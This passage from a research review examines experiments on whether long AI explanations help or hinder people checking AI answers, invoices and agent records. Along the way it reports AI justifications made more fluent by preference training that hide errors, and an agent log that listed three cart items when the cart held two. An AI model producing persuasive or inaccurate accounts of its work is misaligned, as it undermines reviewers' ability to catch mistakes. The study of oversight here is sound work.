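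Eight of the outputs were right, and the researchers planted errors in the other seven. They divided the outputs, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into a short, a medium and a long third. For each third, they estimated how often people correctly judged the right outputs and the wrong ones. The table shows these estimates and the d′ and acceptance bias calculated from them.

| Output length | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected (95% interval) | d′ | Acceptance bias |
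|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% (13–42%) | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 81% | 54% (36–71%) | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Long | 80% | 31% (17–49%) | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Participants caught about half of the errors in medium-length outputs and far fewer in short or long ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this advantage and call it a potential "sweet spot". An appealing explanation is that a short output gives people too little to check and a long one too much.

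But cognitive load theory predicts that people will do best with short outputs, and here they did worst with them. They accepted wrong short outputs slightly more often than right ones. Length is unlikely to be the cause, since anyone can read 50 words without being overloaded. It is more likely that the short wrong outputs happened to be about difficult questions.

Each question appeared at only one length, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions, even though its statistical model has a term for differences between questions. With seven wrong outputs split among three groups, at least one group had no more than two, so one unusually tricky question could have produced most of the difference.

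The intervals also overlap. If the estimates are roughly independent, a gap as large as the one between medium and long outputs would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the reported model has no similar term for differences between participants, some of whom were presumably better than others at every length.

Friedman and colleagues put the errors only in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, as if an invoice explanation correctly worked out $3,850 and then approved $4,180. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the last two lines. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Errors in real outputs are often harder to find because the explanation supports the wrong answer. If the AI overlooks the 35-hour cap, for example, its explanation may be consistent throughout.

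The longest output had only 150 words, so the experiment can't show what happens when an explanation takes up a page. The researchers also didn't measure cognitive load or reading time. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effects of time spent on it or fatigue.

More explanation can also make people better at catching errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with reasoning problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the problems right. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5%, although the AI alone got only 60%. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and correctly solved 47.5% of the problems it got wrong. Both figures were the highest among the four kinds of support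 tested. Explanations by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy only to 55.5%.

An LSAT problem contains everything a person needs to solve it, so participants could check each step of the explanation against the problem. The people in Steyvers's experiment couldn't do the same with a claim about physics they had never studied. This may be why extra text improved judgement in the LSAT experiment but only raised confidence in Steyvers's. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found that even on LSAT problems, full reasoning traces from a verbose model lowered people's scores, while summaries did not. Its participants were solving the problems, however, rather than reviewing outputs.

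#### More detail for cancer specialists

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), later published in *Applied Ergonomics*, describes an experiment in which 28 participants classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists, and the rest had other roles in breast cancer care. The experiment has an advantage over most others on explanations because its participants were professionals doing a familiar task. A December 2025 report from Stevens Institute of Technology on AI explanations and cancer diagnosis draws on this experiment.

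Participants judged ten images without help, then ten with each of four AI displays. The first display gave only the AI's diagnosis. The second added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the third also marked where the tumour was, and the fourth showed where the AI was more and less confident. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports ratings of mental demand and stress from what appear to be the same 28 clinicians. The table combines the two papers. The last three columns show changes from the diagnosis-only display, on a five-point scale.

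| The AI showed | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | −0.15 | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Marking the location lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the fullest display lowered it by nearly as much. Both drops were statistically significant, though clinicians still did better with any of the displays than without the AI.

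Overload does not explain the drop well. Rezaeian and colleagues blame it for the drop with the fullest display, because clinicians took longer over each image with that display. But clinicians rated mental demand slightly lower with more explanation, and none of the differences was significant. Only stress rose, and the rise was significant with just one display. The other mechanisms fit no better. If clinicians had been persuaded, they should have agreed with the AI more often, but they agreed with it less with the fullest display. If they had been skipping the check, they should have been faster, but they were slower with that display.

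The drop may have had nothing to do with the explanations. Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so those who reached the third display had already judged 30 images and may have been tired. The drop of seven percentage points was also less than one image in ten. If the AI happened to be right about nine images in one set and seven in another, that difference alone could change the scores of clinicians who usually followed its advice.

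Other experiments on medical images are more encouraging. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured an effect on decisions reported better diagnostic performance, and four found no significant change. Some of these gains may have come from the AI's advice rather than its explanation. Most AI explanations for medical images highlight parts of the image, so neither the review nor the Stevens experiment provides much evidence about the effect of an extra paragraph of text.

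### Load and signs of difficulty

Neither Steyvers nor Friedman measured cognitive load, and the studies that measured it with written text rarely counted missed errors. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the long traces of the reasoning model R1 as more demanding, effortful and frustrating than shorter alternatives. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared an ordinary AI assistant with one that adapted its answers to the user's expertise and wrote more for novices. The 13 participants, who took a test under time pressure, rated their mental demand at 5.31 with the adaptive assistant and 5.00 with the ordinary one. The researchers mention wordiness as a plausible reason, but the adaptive assistant was also slower, and participants reported slightly less effort with it. With so few people, a difference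 this small could easily be chance.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues that provides stronger evidence that length can raise cognitive load. Longer dialogues and more information increased people's load, which made them more inclined to stop using the system. This supports the claim that reading more is harder work, but it doesn't show whether people under the extra load make worse judgements.

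Wang and colleagues looked for difficulty outside the laboratory by analysing more than 84,000 conversations about money or health. American users of ChatGPT and Gemini had these conversations between July and October 2025 and had agreed to share them for research. The researchers could not ask these users how hard they were thinking, so they looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating or rewording an earlier request, and users saying that the AI's response was confusing or asking what it meant.

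Length had no fixed relation to either sign. In both subjects, users were less likely to repeat themselves after longer responses. The odds fell by about 0.3% for each additional word, or roughly a quarter for 100 words. This may be because short answers more often leave something out, so the user has to ask again.

In conversations about money, longer responses went with more requests for clarification if the text was dense, and with fewer if it was thin. Dense text had more nouns, verbs and adjectives for each function word such as "the" or "of". This result is compatible with cognitive load theory, since a long and dense passage may require a reader to combine more pieces of information at once. But Wang and colleagues did not find the same pattern in conversations about health, and their measure of density counts parts of speech, which is a very crude substitute for counting the pieces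 of information a reader must combine.

The user's goal made a clearer difference. Among conversations about money, those in which the user was trying to learn something had about 2.6 times the odds of a request for clarification as those in which the user wasn't. Conversations in which the user simply wanted a fact had lower odds. People who are learning may therefore reveal difficulty that people with other goals don't have, or at least don't mention.

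A bigger problem with applying these results to reviewing is that the data wouldn't show whether reviewers had been persuaded or had skipped checking. A reviewer who reads that "the hours billed are in line with the contract", believes it and approves the invoice has no reason to repeat a question or ask for clarification, so the conversation might even look smoother. The study is also correlational, and harder questions may get longer answers. It is good evidence against a general rule that longer responses are harder to use, but it doesn't show whether people accept more wrong answers when responses are longer.

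### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would vary length while holding the relevant content fixed. For the supplier's invoice, the short version could give the 38 hours, the $110 rate and the 35-hour cap. The long version would repeat those sentences exactly and add material that the experimenters had classified as surplus before seeing any results. Every output would appear at every length, with different reviewers seeing different versions, as in Steyvers's experiment. Friedman and colleagues recommend improving their study in a similar way, by using outputs of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. A range extending to at least 400 words would be better, because many real explanations are that long.

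Assigning length at random would also remove a cue that reviewers may rely on at work. If a system writes more when a question is difficult, a long explanation may be a sign that the answer is wrong. An experiment that kept the explanations at their original lengths could not separate the effect of this cue from the effect of length itself.

The experiments should use errors that an AI system made by itself in ordinary work. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces the text that best supports that answer. If so, natural errors will seldom look like a switch at the end. But to use natural errors, the experimenters would need specialists to establish the right answer in each case. They would also have to leave out some wrong outputs, because adding the missing fact to the explanation would mean rewriting the AI's reasoning.

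Reviewers should be people who do this kind of checking for a living, and they should have access to the contract and the invoice. Otherwise, as in Steyvers's experiment, their sensitivity may already be too low for a long explanation to reduce it. They should also be free to ignore the explanation, as reviewers are at work. Including a group that sees only the AI's output would show whether a long explanation is worse than none or only worse than a short one.

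To measure load, the experimenters could use a secondary task and ask reviewers to rate their mental effort after each output. They should also record reading time and whether the reviewer opened the contract. To test the predictions that distinguish overload, persuasion and skipped checking, they could include both simple checks and checks that require combining several clauses, and pay some reviewers more for correct verdicts.

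Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Friedman's, in which participants made 168 judgements of wrong outputs across all three lengths. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of wrong outputs with short explanations and 40% with long ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 350 judgements of wrong outputs at each length, and more in practice because judgements by the same person are not independent. Sixty reviewers who each judged six wrong outputs at each of three lengths would provide 360 per length.

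Showing each reviewer 18 wrong outputs is manageable if half of the outputs are wrong, since each reviewer would then judge 36. But people catch fewer errors when errors are rare, and a company would not use an AI system that is wrong half the time. If only one output in ten were wrong, each reviewer would have to judge 180. At three minutes per output, that is nine hours of work for each reviewer, or 540 hours of professional time for all sixty.

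## Experiments on what the extra text says

Several researchers have given people different kinds of text about the same answers, such as a reasoning trace, an argument or a list of sources, rather than padding a fixed explanation. The length of the text seems to have mattered less than what people could check with it.

### Traces, summaries and arguments

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, so that their verdicts would depend on what they read. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct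 verdict. The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, which makes them more realistic than planted ones.

Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The fourth group read an argument for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it, limited to 250 words per side. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments. The table shows the results and the d′ and acceptance bias calculated from the acceptance rates.

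| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

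People who read the traces had the highest d′ of any group, meaning they were best at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's worked example, the trace is by far the longest of these texts. If long text overloads people, trace readers should have done worse than summary readers.

This does not fit well with the paper's abstract, which describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but the same share of the wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the description a little better, because it raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones. Acceptance bias rose in both groups, so persuasion may well have contributed, but sensitivity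 also rose.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with its tables. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and lower, between 40.9% and 43.9%, in the other four groups, and the results section contains no significance tests. They also describe the two-sided arguments as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. People who saw the summary also did both, and people who saw the trace did so by a very small margin.

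Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so each false acceptance rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If we treat every verdict as independent, a gap in d′ as large as the one between the trace and the bare answer would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The experiment can't establish that traces help people, but it is evidence against the idea that traces greatly harm people's judgement, at least when people have only eight answers to review and money at stake on each.

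#### Readers who knew the answer

Before each problem, people reported whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Their accuracy depended on this as well as on what they read.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
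| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with either a summary or no explanation. People who could not solve the problem did worst with no explanation and best with the full trace. This looks like the expertise reversal effect from research on teaching.

This result would be among the best evidence for applying cognitive load theory to reviewers if it were based on more verdicts. The paper doesn't give the number of verdicts behind each percentage, but 61.5% and 63.6% are consistent with 8 out of 13 and 7 out of 11. People also sorted themselves into these categories, and someone who wrongly believes they know the answer differs from an expert.

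#### Explanations that people found helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, using only the problem and the answer, so the arguments could not describe how R1 had reached that answer.

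People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. Their verdicts were more accurate when they called it unhelpful (66.7% right, compared with 55.8%). The paper's figures imply that R1 was wrong in about 56% of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful and about 45% of those where they found it helpful. So a confusing trace may have been a weak sign of a wrong answer. People may have picked up on that sign, and tidying the text would remove it.

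The worked example shows that a summary can also leave out calculations. In the trace, R1 evaluates an integral step by step and checks whether the rule it relies on applies. The summary replaces most of this with "After performing the necessary calculations". If R1 had made a mistake in those calculations, no reader could have found it from the summary.

### Arguments on both sides

Showing arguments both for and against an answer produced the lowest false acceptance rate, 46.9%, and about the same acceptance bias as showing the answer alone. This was true even though the two-sided arguments had up to twice as many words as the one-sided argument.

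It isn't obvious why the case against an answer should help, because the model that wrote it didn't know whether the answer was wrong. In the worked example, R1 is right and every objection is hypothetical, such as that R1 might have misapplied the symmetry rule, or that a wrong sign in one step would have led to option B. A reviewer who can do the mathematics can use these objections to decide what to check, but one who can't learns only that mistakes are possible, as they are in any answer.

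General doubt has a drawback when most outputs are right. Suppose that one output in ten is wrong and that people accept outputs at the rates in the first table. Out of 1,000 outputs, readers of the two-sided arguments would accept about 7 fewer wrong ones than readers of the trace, but they would also reject about 66 more right ones. The two-sided version is better only if approving a wrong output does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is true of the supplier's invoice, but probably not of a spelling suggestion.

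*Show me the evidence* describes a related proposal called "evaluative AI", in which the system makes no recommendation. Instead, it presents evidence for and against each possible conclusion, and the person chooses. This avoids a one-sided argument for a single answer, but it leaves much more of the work to the person.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

*Justified or Just Convincing?* introduces a score for how well a justification helps people judge an answer, called balanced verifiability. It starts with verdicts on answers that come without any justification. These sort the answers into four groups: right answers that raters accepted, right answers that they rejected, wrong answers that they accepted, and wrong answers that they rejected. Raters then judge answers in each group with the justification in front of them, and

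verifiability = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) ÷ 4,

where each c is the share of correct verdicts in one of the groups. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Like d′, the score doesn't go up just because a reviewer tends to accept answers. Someone who accepts everything is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, so they score 0.5 however accurate the AI is. The score also weights easy and hard answers equally, so a justification won't score highly just because it accompanies answers that anyone could check.

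The researchers tested 19 university students on contest-level mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, with at most four minutes per answer and no scratch paper. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is four verdicts out of 152, so it is no evidence that justifications do harm. The justifications may have added little for students who could work out most of the answers themselves.

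When AI raters had to answer without writing out any reasoning, seeing a justification raised their accuracy on the same problems from 55.0% to 84.8%. These raters had much more to gain from someone else's reasoning. People benefited similarly in the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where seeing the AI's explanation as well as its answer raised their accuracy from 27.5% to 47.5% on the problems the AI got wrong.

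#### Rewording compared with new information

For the rest of the study, three AI models replaced the human raters. Their agreement with the students was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used the models to test whether rewriting a justification, without changing the answer, would make errors easier to spot.

One of the rewrites closely matches the remedy that cognitive load theory recommends. A language model removed restatements of the question, filler phrases, repeated facts and transitional padding, with instructions to keep every distinct step. On grade-school arithmetic problems, verifiability fell by 0.058 to 0.080 for all three models whose justifications the researchers rewrote. On harder mathematics and on factual questions, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.043. Numbered steps and a more formal style gave similarly mixed results.

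AI raters don't have human working memory, so this experiment can't show whether padding overloads people, but it can show whether the removed text was useful for reaching a verdict. On the arithmetic problems, it apparently was. For instance, restating a figure from the question next to the step that uses it makes a copying error easier to see. Alternatively, the rewriting model, which was small at eight billion parameters, may sometimes have damaged the reasoning it was supposed to shorten.

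Choosing answers by length didn't help consistently either. The researchers had three models answer each question and picked the shortest or longest of five answers from each model. On the harder mathematics problems, picking the shortest changed verifiability by +0.010, −0.104 and +0.051 for the three models. Picking the longest raised it by 0.001 to 0.043 on those problems, but lowered it for two of the three models on a set of factual questions.

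Adding information from outside the justification worked better. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed. Verifiability rose in all six tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. This method didn't work reliably for factual questions, perhaps because several attempts can repeat the same false claim. For those questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and inserted its objections in brackets, which raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086.

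The bracketed notes are a fairly generous test, because they give the rater a better-informed model's assessment of what is wrong. A human reviewer who reads "this figure is incorrect" and rejects the output is mostly trusting a second AI instead of the first. That may be sensible, but a company that has a stronger model to check every claim might as well use that model to answer the original question.

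#### Training and convincing mistakes

The same study compared a small model, Tulu, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's preferences. This kind of training makes AI explanations long. Tulu's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 66% to 82%. AI raters missed some of its wrong answers when they saw no justification. When they saw one, they caught 72% of those errors before Tulu's preference training and 60% after it. The researchers suggest that preference training makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which hides the mistakes.

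Another explanation is that a better model gets only the harder problems wrong, and errors on those problems are harder to spot whatever the style. The score accounts for difficulty only roughly, by sorting answers according to whether raters judged them correctly at first.

A similar doubt applies to the claim that, across all five sets of questions, more accurate models have less verifiable justifications. On the harder mathematics problems, two models that were right at least 98% of the time scored only 0.52 and 0.57. But there were 200 questions, so one model gave about four wrong answers and the other about three. Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time on the same problems and had the highest score, 0.83.

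### Sources people can check

The clearest human evidence on the content of explanations comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In this study, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from an AI. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

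| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values of d′ result from the choice of questions. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

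Explanations mostly raised acceptance bias. Sources raised sensitivity and slightly lowered the bias, because people agreed with more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources brought the bias back up and raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. This gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but links in AI answers often aren't. Some people treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, so bad links could make wrong answers more convincing.

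Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier. Still, people accepted the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and the reader of the long invoice explanation has to notice the same kind of conflict.

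#### Evidence on the same screen

People look at evidence much more often when it is easier to reach. The 208 participants in *Show me the evidence* decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or leave it for further research. They could open two documents on the same screen as the verdict. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both, and only three people never opened any.

When people had the documents available, the kind of explanation made little difference. Those who saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.98. Those who also saw a written justification used 76.1% and 39.5%, and d′ was again 0.98. With an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, d′ was 1.03. None of these differences was statistically significant.

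The explanations did change what people read. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those given a justification and 55% of those given an account of the uncertainty. People with an explanation apparently relied on it in place of some of the documents, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The researchers had edited the explanations for quality, and each one referred to passages in the documents, so vaguer explanations might have been worse substitutes.

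Showing people more detail about the evidence doesn't always help. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one to passages in scientific papers, and marks the unsupported ones. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, using both this interface and an ordinary one with citations. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface, which they found cluttered, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a tiring task, which sounds more like they skipped checking than like they were persuaded.

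### Evidence and advocacy

The argument's second premise is that much of a long AI explanation doesn't serve the reviewer's task and only takes up working memory. These experiments suggest dividing the text into evidence and advocacy, rather than into useful and surplus text.

Text is evidence if it would probably have looked different had the output been wrong. In terms of probability, a reviewer should update like this:

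odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this text if the output is right ÷ chance of this text if it is wrong).

Advocacy is text that is about equally likely to appear whether the output is right or wrong, so it should not change a reviewer's estimate of the odds that the output is right. If it persuades reviewers, it does so without giving them a good reason to accept the output.

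Two of the experiments deliberately used explanations written to defend a given answer. Palod and colleagues told a model to explain why an answer was correct, even when it wasn't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used similar instructions, though the researchers found the resulting explanations much like what ChatGPT writes when simply asked the question.

Explanations for wrong answers can still contain signs of the mistake. Contradictions appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones, so a contradiction was strong evidence of a mistake. Finding no contradiction was only weak evidence that the answer was right. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. A reader who feels sure of the answer after reading a smooth, consistent explanation is more confident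 than its consistency justifies.

The second premise therefore needs to distinguish harmless extra text from extra text that supports the output. A reviewer may lose a few seconds reading that hourly contracts are common in design work. The sentence "The hours billed are in line with the contract" is shorter and easier to read, but it can do more harm, even without overloading the reviewer, because a reviewer who believes it has no reason to compare the hours with the cap.

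Shortening an explanation can also remove the evidence and leave the advocacy. If an editor kept only the last two sentences of the long invoice explanation, the reviewer would read an assurance that the hours are in line with the contract and a recommendation to pay $4,180. Those sentences put almost no load on working memory, but a reviewer who relied on them would approve the overpayment.

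## Long agent records and how they are laid out

Checking the supplier's invoice only requires comparing two numbers. Overload is more plausible when an AI agent has visited a dozen web pages, filled in forms and done calculations. The record of these steps can take up many screens, and a reviewer may have to combine facts from several screens to judge the result.

A long record is also harder to dismiss as padding, because any step could contain the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents generating reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. They argue that to follow this output, a reviewer must keep the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces do little to reduce this load on working memory.

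### What a record contains

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The agent's record starts with the task and a plan, followed by a description of every action, with summaries between groups of actions, and a final answer. A second panel shows screenshots of the browser, and the reviewer can click an icon beside an action to see the matching screenshot.

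One of the tasks was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year:

saving = 4 × cost of one visit for the family − cost of the annual passes.

The cost of a visit depends on the price for each age group, the day, and whether the family lives in Washington State. If the agent's price for the five-year-old is $5 too low, its answer will be off by $20, even if every other step is right. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to notice that one figure among many actions and screenshots.

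Other errors are things the agent failed to do, so they don't appear in any step. When the agent had to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe website, its usual mistake was not scrolling down to the examples in the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. A reviewer could check every step and still not learn about the recipes the agent never saw.

The record can also be wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

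### Errors in a verbose record

In the first of the three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran the aquarium, recipe and pizza tasks at the same time. All knew about AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. Nine complained that its text, plans or screenshots were verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back."

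Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten at the recipe task and one of nine at the pizza task. A person could notice an error and be unable to correct it, so these are not false acceptance rates. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people in the study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

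The study had no shorter record for comparison, so it can't show that verbosity caused these oversights. Handling three tasks at once may have contributed. Some participants also saw a possible problem and didn't act on it. Limited working memory doesn't explain why one of them, after noticing that the agent wasn't using the official website, said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Some of the errors were also matters of opinion. Three participants noticed that aquarium tickets cost different amounts on different days, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A reviewer may not know the right answer until they see in the record that there was a choice to make.

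### Three ways to summarise a record

The researchers next tried replacing the long record with a summary as the main thing to read. They made three kinds by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary justified the answer in a short text and linked phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

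Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the earlier study, judged finished tasks with each kind of summary and could still open the full record. They could call an output right or wrong, or say they had too little information. For some tasks, the researchers counted this last answer as correct.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | Correct verdicts on right outputs | Average time per task |
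|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Reviewers did best with the specification, but each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong outputs are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Even if we ignore the difference in tasks and treat the verdicts as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the flowchart and the specification about 8% of the time.

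Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative. Six participants accepted a wrong output at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes this mistake easy because an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price. This looks more like persuasion than overload, since a flowchart is easy to take in and leaves out most of the detail.

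The specification succeeded even though people spent over two minutes longer on each task when using it. They also consulted the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Some found the specification disjointed and went to the record to find out how the agent had reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this inconvenience might have encouraged people to think harder.

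Participants ranked the original interface, which showed the long record, below all the summaries in overall preference. But the eight who also ranked them by how well they supported checking put the original first on average, because of its detail.

### Faster checking with the same errors missed

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Next to each requirement, a green tick meant the agent had met it, a yellow question mark meant it had found too little information, and a red cross meant it had found a contradiction. Reviewers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted.

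Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four outputs and a version of the original for the other four, with a soft limit of five minutes per output. They could also search the web themselves.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can go on the same scale:

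g = correction × (average with new interface − average with old interface) ÷ standard deviation.

The correction is a factor slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. For example, participants who correctly identified an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the old interface and 229.6 with the new one. The combined standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the gap is −41.2 ÷ 61.7 = −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

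| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to a verdict when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two verdicts out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface and accepted the other 11, a false acceptance rate of 46%. The difference therefore came entirely from the correct outputs. Participants rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one.

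The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have made finding errors faster. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly more certain. If it is real, it is a serious drawback, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer are less likely to ask someone else to check it. With the new interface, participants were more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23).

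Cognitive load theory predicts that an interface that requires less searching will leave people more capacity for checking. If overload was why they missed errors, they should have missed fewer with the new interface. A defender of the theory can reply that the new interface added its own load, since participants said there was still too much to verify and half found its many components hard to learn. Participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have evened out the results.

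A simpler reason why the new interface didn't reveal more errors is that the researchers based its ticks on the agent's own account. If the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a clear green tick repeating the mistake. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was clear, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### The same reasoning in four layouts

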